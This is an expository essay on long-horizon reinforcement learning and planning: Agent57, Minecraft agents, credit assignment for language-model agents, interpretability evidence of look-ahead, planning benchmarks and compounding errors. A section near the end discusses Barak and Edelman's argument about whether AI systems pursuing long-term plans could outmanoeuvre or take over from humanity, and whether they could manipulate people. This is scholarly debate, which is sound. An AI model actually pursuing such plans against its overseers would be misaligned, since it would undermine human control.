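Agent57 explores without loading saved games. It gives itself an additional reward for novelty, so that it has something to learn from before the game pays anything. If rᵉ is the reward from the game and rⁱ the reward for novelty, it learns from

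r = rᵉ + βrⁱ.

The novelty reward is high when a screen differs from earlier ones in the same episode, and up to five times as high if it also differs from those seen over the whole of training. The weight β sets how much novelty counts.

The program learns 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 15 decisions a second, a reward's weight halves after about 5 seconds with the lowest discount factor and nearly 8 minutes with the highest. Policies that seek novelty use lower discount factors, and those that pursue the game's score use higher ones. At the start of each episode, a selection rule chooses one of the 32, based partly on which have scored well recently. On some games, it chose exploratory policies more often early in training and policies with higher discount factors later.

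Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play. Skiing was the last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that Skiing needs a high discount factor, which makes total rewards vary more between episodes, so the program needs more data. A simpler agent with the discount factor fixed at 0.9999 also passed the benchmark on Skiing, but that setting made it unstable across the full set of games.

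Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57's tests used easier, mostly deterministic conditions, so its 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge are not directly comparable with Go-Explore's score.

These amounts of play depend on the method as much as on the game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a later agent, MEME. On Bowling, Agent57 scored 34 after a billion frames and 240 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 262 after 200 million.

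### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game of mining and building in a randomly generated 3D world. To collect a diamond, a player first gathers wood and makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace and makes an iron pickaxe, the weakest tool that can collect a diamond. A player who misses any of these steps can't complete the ones after it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced players take 20 minutes on average to collect a diamond, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The complete game, which ends with a fight against a dragon, takes much longer.

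OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) used human play to address the problem of exploration. Contractors recorded the game along with their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video, then used it to label a much larger collection of online videos that had no record of the actions. A policy learned to imitate the players in the labelled videos, and reinforcement learning then improved it until it could collect diamonds.

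Imitation helps so much because exploration then starts from a policy that is more likely to succeed. A policy that has learned to choose each correct action 90% of the time completes a 20-step sequence in about 12% of attempts, instead of one in a trillion.

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; later version in *Nature*, 2025) describes it as the first algorithm to do so "from scratch", with the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the situation and the reward will change after an action. It then trains its policy on sequences this model generates, so it can practise many more times than it plays the real game.

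DreamerV3 received a reward for each new item on the way to the diamond, such as the first log, the first stone pickaxe and the first iron ingot, so "from scratch" does not mean that it learned from the diamond alone. If 12 such rewards were spread evenly over 24,000 actions, they would be 2,000 actions apart. The world model let it learn more from each hour of play, but people supplied the order of the steps through the rewards. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can learn a long plan from well-placed rewards than that it can discover one without them.

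Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the game. It learned a world model from 2,500 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had collected from contractors, which included the players' actions and notes of in-game events. That is about 180 million actions at the pace of an experienced player. Dreamer 4 then practised inside the world model, and in real games it sometimes reached diamonds. The tests used raw images, ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and 60-minute episodes that began with no items. Since people had already found the route, Dreamer 4 did not have to solve the exploration problem, but it still had to learn which actions to take in situations that did not exactly match the recordings.

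### Does a longer horizon need more data?

In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that a longer horizon requires more experience, and that the number of episodes needed must grow at least polynomially with the horizon, even when the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 1. The cap makes the comparison fair, because a longer game would otherwise have more reward at stake.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the conjecture false. They consider a game with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, where no reward is negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best possible one after a number of episodes of order

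(S³A³ log²H / ε³) · log(SA/ε) · (S²A log(HS/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The horizon H appears in this bound only inside logarithms, so increasing H from a thousand steps to a million makes the bound less than eight times larger. If the bound grew linearly with H, it would become a thousand times larger.

Longer episodes help because they also contain more observations. The algorithm stores what happened each time it took a given action in a given state. It can then piece these observations together to simulate how a different policy would have done, without playing another episode.

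The result is consistent with the 1-in-a-trillion example, because those odds apply only to random play. Suppose the 20-step sequence works like a combination lock, in which a wrong action ends the attempt. A program that recognises each position and remembers which actions failed there rules out one wrong action with every failure. With three wrong actions at each of the 20 positions, it can fail at most 60 times, so it opens the lock by the 61st attempt. Go-Explore's archive uses the same principle on a larger scale.

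*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later proved a similar logarithmic dependence on the horizon for a program that explores before it knows what the reward will be. According to *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022), a 2021 paper was the first to remove the horizon from the bound entirely, but its bound grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2022 paper proved a bound that grows polynomially instead.

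These theorems all count episodes, and each episode of a longer game still takes more time to play. They also assume that the program can tell all the states apart and visit the important ones repeatedly. The bound of Wang and colleagues grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, which makes it useless for a game played from raw images. If every different sequence of actions leads to a different state, even 20 steps with 4 choices each create more than a trillion states. In such a game, a longer horizon does make learning harder, because the program has to learn about many more states. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon, and looks for methods that can learn from nearby goals and then reach distant ones.

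### What the effective horizon predicts

The effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues concerns the largely random exploration that most practical programs use. Its definition comes from an algorithm that extends their rule of judging each action by random play to sequences of actions. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions, with m random games after each one, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward.

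With A actions and T steps, there are Aᵏ sequences to try at each of T steps, and each needs m episodes of T steps. The total cost is

T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m).

The effective horizon H is the smallest possible value of the exponent, k + log_A m, at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. (This H is different from the full horizon in the theorem above.)

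Laidlaw and colleagues use three examples to separate late rewards from rare ones. If only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the game. If the player earns a point for every correct action until the first mistake, the effective horizon is very short. It stays equally short if the player receives all those points at the end, because a wrong first action always leads to a total of 0 and a correct one to at least 1, so a few random games are enough to tell them apart. A late reward is therefore much easier to learn from if it reflects partial success than if it is all or nothing.

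Across 155 small environments, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of data PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. The worst-case bound based on the full horizon had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would find the best policy within five million steps. That accuracy is less impressive for DQN, which succeeded in 75% of the environments. The team also chose the prediction cut-off that gave the best result on the same data.

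The measure was less accurate at predicting the effect of changes to the reward. The team added intermediate rewards to 33 of the environments to make 77 new versions. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the amount of data needed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure did better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70.

Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the game's states, so nobody can do it for StarCraft II or Minecraft. The measure also doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. As a partial check, the team ran their simple algorithm on seven full-length Atari games. It beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of them on three others, which suggests that the idea applies beyond the small environments.

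### Credit assignment in language-model agents

Language-model agents have an advantage in exploring because their training on text makes sensible actions much more likely than random ones, but credit assignment is still difficult. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a common setup in which an agent takes a series of actions, such as calls to a search tool, then gives a final answer. The agent receives a reward R of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, with no reward for the earlier steps.

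Many developers train such agents with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The basic method gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so training encourages a pointless search in a successful attempt and discourages a good one in a failed attempt. These errors may average out over many attempts, but that takes more data. If all 8 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 8 attempts in about 92% of its groups, so exploration can still limit learning.

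*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that spreading one final reward over more decisions adds no information about which of them mattered. It also cautions that no general formula can tell how much noise this adds based on the task's length alone, since it also depends on how the actions are related and what baseline the method subtracts.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to assess individual steps. After an attempt ends, the model reviews its actions and the outcome, then estimates how much each action contributed. Training combines these estimates with the result of the whole attempt. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, the method improved the success rate over GRPO by 7.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by 13.8% on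 ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the separate review. It uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words to set how much credit depends on the individual step and how much on the whole attempt. Its method had the highest average success rate of those compared on the same two benchmarks.

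Both results suggest that assigning credit more precisely makes training more effective, but WebShop and ALFWorld tasks usually take at most a few dozen actions. The hindsight method also depends on the model recognising its own mistakes. That may be harder in a task with hundreds of steps, where an early error can look harmless until much later.

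## Do these systems look ahead, and how far does it pay?

Raiman and colleagues decoded upcoming attacks from OpenAI Five's internal state but did not test whether altering that state would change where the heroes went. Other researchers have since run this kind of test on a chess network, a network that solves box-pushing puzzles and a language model that writes rhyming verse. None of the three systems used a search program in these tests.

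The evidence comes from two methods. A *probe*, like the decoders that Raiman and colleagues trained, predicts something such as a future move from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. An *intervention* changes some activations while the network runs. If changing those that encode a future move also changes the present move, the network was using them.

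### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, the project that also produced BT4. The full Leela engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, but the team removed the search and kept only the network that proposes moves, which processes each position once. This network has 15 layers, each with separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

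They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version of it did not, because those were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like it just loses a piece unless White has considered the rook move, which comes at the third ply.

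For the intervention, the team made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing one piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations of a single square in a single layer with those from the altered copy. If the network takes the rook move into account before it moves the knight, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

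Replacing the activations of the third-ply destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any square without an obvious role in the puzzle averaged only 0.55. The researchers traced part of the mechanism to one connection that often carries information from the third-ply destination back to the first. Setting only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

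A probe also predicted the third-ply destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Probe accuracy fell between the third ply and the fifth, and was low at the seventh, though still higher than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven plies (four moves by the player and three replies) is near the network's limit. In another set of 609 puzzles, disturbing the squares of one line of play often made the network choose an alternative line, which suggests that it evaluates more than one.

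By itself, this network has a Lichess rating above 2600. Looking about seven plies ahead in sharp positions may therefore be enough for very strong play if the network also judges positions well. The evidence covers only those sharp positions, and the network may play many ordinary ones without looking ahead. In 83% of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

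Even when the network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer, which gives the move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. They collected 8,648 such positions, using nearly the same criteria that had given Jenner and colleagues 23,601 solved positions.

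The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these failures. About 87% of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the team pushed the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the positions. A learned preference for sound positional play had made it miss tactics it had already calculated, which is nearly the reverse of the old reputation of chess programs.

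### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a bad early push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no separate component for predicting how the board will change. It learned from 250 million moves and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

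The team trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of the four directions or "never". A probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent holds for that square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They cover the rest of the puzzle rather than a fixed number of moves.

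Bush and colleagues then tested whether these routes guide the agent. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the pattern that the probes had associated with "never" to the activations along the short route, and marked the start of the long route with the pattern for stepping onto it. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. In another 200 levels, the same method made the agent push a box the long way round in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

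The agent also planned better with more time. When the team made it stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. It isn't obvious why this would happen if the agent were only following fixed habits. The agent built its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

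*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar Sokoban network does this. Certain activations represent pushing a box from a given square in a given direction, and the network's learned weights extend them into a route, square by square. Obstacles add negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can replace it.

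Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well. The whole board is visible, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the network can represent a route at the matching positions in its memory. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in other networks and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

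### Rhymes in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without planning how the line will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. In one example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

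The researchers found activations representing "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line, although they had guessed that it would write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", the line ended in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen its last word about seven words in advance, and the choice shaped the words in between.

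*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of the goal appears early, from backward planning, in which that representation influences the words leading up to the goal. A model has to do both before its behaviour counts as planning, and the study reports evidence of this in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line and the line break after it, in a pattern that seems to emerge in larger models. The probe result is weaker evidence on its own, because the last word of the first line already determines the rhyme, so a probe at that position could succeed just by detecting how the word sounds.

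| System | What researchers found inside it | How far ahead | Did changing it change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | the next objective | 30 to 90 seconds | not tested |
| Leela chess network | destination squares of later moves | 3 plies reliably, 7 weakly | yes |
| Sokoban agent | routes for the player and the boxes | the rest of a small puzzle | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | the rhyme word | one line, about 7 words | yes |

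### Planning tests for language models

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues began testing language models on PlanBench, their collection of problems from classical planning research. In its best-known problems, called Blocksworld, the model has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems.

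In 2024 the group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model that reasoned at length before answering. It solved about 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, so the early scores were soon out of date. Its score fell to about 53% when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged. On larger problems that take 20 to 40 steps, its score fell to about 24%.

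Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help when combined with software that checks or solves the problem. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) report in *SokoBench* that o1-preview solved about 10 to 12% of Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% with an external planner.

Monti and colleagues greatly simplified Sokoban so that they could measure the effect of length alone. Each puzzle is a straight corridor, one square wide, with the player at one end, a target at the other and one box in between. The solution is always to keep moving in one direction. A model had to write out all the moves at once, and one move too many or too few counted as a failure. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and each model attempted every length eight times in each of four orientations.

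They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini, although they call the last one GPT-5 when describing the set-up. Accuracy fell consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models solved almost none of the longest corridors. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had an unexplained peak at around 50 squares, which the team suspects came from memorisation. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

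Monti and colleagues suggest that the results point to a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but they also believe that most of the errors come from miscounting the squares. Their follow-up test supports the second explanation. They had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in a formal language, and a conventional planning program then worked out the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. Syntax errors caused only 7 of about 320 runs to fail.

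A corridor also requires no real choice between different sequences of moves. A player who saw the board after every move could solve it without looking ahead, by pushing the box again each time. The 25-move figure is therefore better evidence about keeping count over a long answer than about planning. Tower of Hanoi experiments with language models raise a similar doubt.

### Step-by-step reasoning and look-ahead

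In some tasks, a choice that looks good at first leads to failure later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested agents on questions that require following links through a database of facts. For example, to find the country where a film's director was born, the agent should follow links from the film to its director, then to the director's birthplace, and then to the country. A link from the film to "country of release" may match the words of the question better, but it leads to the wrong answer.

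Their central claim is that a language model reasoning step by step acts like a greedy player. If û(s, a) is a score for how promising action a looks in state s, such a player always takes the action with the highest û. Thinking harder may improve the score, but the score still describes only the next step. Wang and colleagues compared this strategy with three others:

- Beam search keeps several of the best partial paths instead of one, but still ranks them by their step-by-step scores.
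- Simple look-ahead tries out a few short continuations before it chooses a step.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates many continuations, by default three steps deep, and has the model compare the results. It uses those comparisons to revise its estimate of the first step, takes that step and then plans again.

| Strategy | Correct on CWQ | Correct on WebQSP | Correct on GrailQA | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
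|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The scores on the three standard question sets are averages over four models and two agent designs. As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly for the single-step strategy and beam search and more slowly for look-ahead. Most of the difference came from the choice of first link. The strategies all performed equally well when the team forced them to start with the correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

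Beam search helped less because a wide search can still discard the right path early. Suppose it keeps the ten best partial paths, and eleven bad first steps look better than the good one. The search drops the good step before exploring what follows it. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen at any fixed width, and that looking one step further avoids it in their example.

A short look-ahead has a similar weakness if the reward comes slightly too late for it. For a task with H steps and a planner that looks k steps ahead, Wang and colleagues construct cases in which the planner's total reward falls short of the best possible by at least

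R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 101 steps, the shortfall is 25 such rewards for a planner that looks 3 steps ahead, 10 for one that looks 9 ahead and 4 for one that looks 24 ahead. This is a worst case, in which every reward lies one step beyond the planner's reach and the misleading action always looks slightly better.

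The experiments show clearly that look-ahead helps these agents, but they don't establish that reasoning is inherently greedy, which Wang and colleagues assume in their model. A language model can look ahead by writing "if I take this link, I will end up at a list of release dates" before it acts. The findings on rhymes also show that a model that writes one word at a time can choose a word to set up a later one.

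Their results on ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks, raise the same doubt. An agent that alternated between short thoughts and actions succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without external search. Wang and colleagues describe that agent as partly looking ahead. The near tie suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of an explicit planner, at least on tasks of this length.

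These results also come from older models. Wang and colleagues ran the database tests on LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which date from 2024, and the models in *SokoBench* came out in 2025. Such scores can change quickly, as they did on Blocksworld between GPT-4 and o1-preview, so none of these numbers should be taken as a limit for the models of late 2026.

### How deep should a planner search?

The database tests favour look-ahead because the agent can try a link and know exactly where it leads. Most planners have to rely on a model of the world that is partly wrong, so a longer plan includes more of the model's errors.

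Suppose a robot can collect a prize worth 5 points two steps away or one worth 10 points ten steps away, and has time for only one attempt. Its model predicts that every step will succeed, but it actually has a 10% chance of falling at each step, which ends the attempt. A planner that looks ten steps ahead compares 5 with 10 and chooses the distant prize, which is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 points on average. A planner that looks only five steps ahead doesn't look far enough to find the distant prize, so it chooses the near one, which is worth 5 × 0.9², or about 4.1 points on average. It does better because it ignores the part of the future where its model's predictions are least accurate.

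| Real chance of falling per step | Near prize, found with a 5-step plan | Distant prize, chosen with a 10-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The shorter plan is better once the real chance of falling exceeds about 8%. The error comes from the model's estimate of that chance. A planner using the true chance could look ten steps ahead and still choose correctly in every row.

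Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis analysed a more general version of this problem in 2015. Their planner learns its model from limited data, and the discount factor γ sets its horizon, with a lower γ giving a shorter horizon. They showed that planning with a lower γ than the one used to judge the result can produce better behaviour. One reason resembles overfitting in statistics. With a longer horizon, more policies could be the best, so the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. The best planning horizon becomes longer as more data improves the model.

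FLARE replans after every step because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that commits to a whole sequence of actions carries its early mistakes through to the end. On ALFWorld, a tree search that committed to its full plan succeeded in 73.5% of tasks, about four percentage points less than FLARE, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2021) measured how much search depth a planning agent needs. They varied MuZero's search in eight environments, including small-board Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. Shallow searches usually did as well as deeper and more complex ones, except on the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning was most useful during training, when it helped the agent gather better experience and gave its policy better moves to learn from.

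A test that removes search during play may therefore greatly understate how much planning contributed, as with the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

### Does intelligence help less with long-term strategy?

Outside games, nobody has an exact model of what will happen over several years. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that this limits how much a more intelligent planner could gain. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from strategies that people can assess only after following them for a long time, such as the direction of a company. They expect AI to have a large advantage in the first and a much smaller one in the second.

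Their main reason is that large social systems are chaotic. Predicting further ahead takes more skill and data, until events become so unpredictable that even the best forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule. In such a system, even a huge advantage in information extends the horizon only modestly. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, for example, a forecaster who starts with an error a thousand times smaller than a rival's can see only about ten months further, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

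Barak and Edelman apply this to the fear that AI systems could outmanoeuvre humanity. They think the relevant contest would be between an AI that pursues long-term plans and humans who use AI engineers and advisers for short-term work. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI staff, and doubt that the first would have a decisive advantage.

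Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, compared with 6.7 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees and 6.2 for mayors. Those chief executives earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that jobs with longer horizons depend less on raw cognitive ability.

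The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. They show who enters each profession, but not how much a higher score improves decisions on the job. Chief executives' average score also rises with firm size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.2 and then 6.7. If larger firms involve longer plans and more people, that pattern suggests the opposite. The comparison also covers only the range of human ability, so it can't show the effect of a much larger difference.

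Barak and Edelman's essay compared social manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where extra intelligence seems to help little. One reader objected that people are much better at this than another dog would be, because they can use tricks such as distraction. Another pointed out that writing a plan for long-term profit is itself a short-term task, which a system could learn from examples of human planning and predictions without having a long-term goal of its own. One of the essayists replied that if people were still far from the point of diminishing returns to intelligence, those with exceptional analytical ability would have a clear advantage as leaders, and that they do not seem to have one.

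The argument from chaos is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. A queen sacrifice in chess can rely on such a chain because the rules are fixed and the opponent's replies are limited. A company can't count on either condition, and the result of Jiang and colleagues suggests that it should plan over a shorter horizon when its predictions are poor. The result also implies that a system with better predictions could benefit from planning further ahead, up to the limit that chaos sets.

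Long-term strategy can also work without detailed predictions. A StarCraft player who builds a second base doesn't need to know where the decisive battle will happen, because the extra income helps in most of the battles that could follow. Choosing investments that help across many possible futures still takes judgement, and a more capable planner might do it better despite the limits on forecasting.

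## Do long tasks fail because small errors add up?

Monti and colleagues found that language models failed on long Sokoban corridors even though the solution was always to keep moving in one direction. One explanation is that each step carries a small risk of error, and these risks add up over a long task. If so, a system could have a correct plan and still rarely finish.

### The simplest model

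Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and a single error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which the success rate has fallen to s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p.

This is the same arithmetic as the half-life of a discounted reward, with p in place of γ.

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
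|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Dividing the 80% length by the 50% length cancels ln p and leaves ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. If the model is right, every agent's 80% length is about a third of its 50% length.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used a similar argument to claim that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that the formula also makes small improvements valuable. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy, but makes the achievable task ten times longer. Both arguments assume that the error rate is constant, errors are independent and the system never corrects its mistakes.

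### When one error leads to others

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a case in which errors are not independent. A program learns by imitating an expert, and chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert gets into. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow. In the worst case, every later step is then wrong too. For a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most about

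ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

The bound Ross and Bagnell proved also grows with the square of the task's length. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task could have up to about 5 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task up to about 20. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The growth is linear if the program can get back on course. If each mistake sets it back at most u steps, the total loss is at most about uεT steps. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a training method called DAgger, in which the program acts for itself and an expert then gives the right action for each situation the program reached, so it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can have a similar benefit, because the program practises in situations that its own errors produce. Neither method helps if the task doesn't allow recovery,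 as when a Sokoban box is stuck in a corner.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-rate model to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He measured length by the minutes a human needs for the task instead of by steps. If an agent's chance of failing is the same in each of those minutes, its success rate on a task of length t is

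2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

The model also explains why an agent that can complete one day's work is less likely to complete two. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding each day, it has only a 25% chance of succeeding on both.

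Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. He judged the fit from charts and called for a formal statistical test. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

Human success rates declined more slowly. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

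### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The same problem affects the agents' results if some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on hard tasks and 240 minutes on easy ones, and half the tasks of each length are hard.

| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 120 minutes | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
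| 240 minutes | almost 0 | 50% | 25% |

If every task had the same constant failure rate, a 45% success rate at one hour would fall to about 20% at two hours. Here the average falls only to 36%, because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks. The agent's failure rate never changes within a task, even though the averages make it look as if the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

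Ord changed his view in 2026. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), later analyses fitted more flexible curves to METR's data, and Ord concluded from them that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this, because constant or even rising failure rates within each task could produce the same curve.

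Running each task more than once provides further evidence. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of 2^(−t/h), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds for both hard and easy tasks, so it also holds for their average. In the example, both runs succeed on 36% of one-hour tasks, the same as the single-run rate at two hours. If the failure rate rises during a task, requiring two successes lowers the success rate as much as lengthening the task by a factor of less than two.

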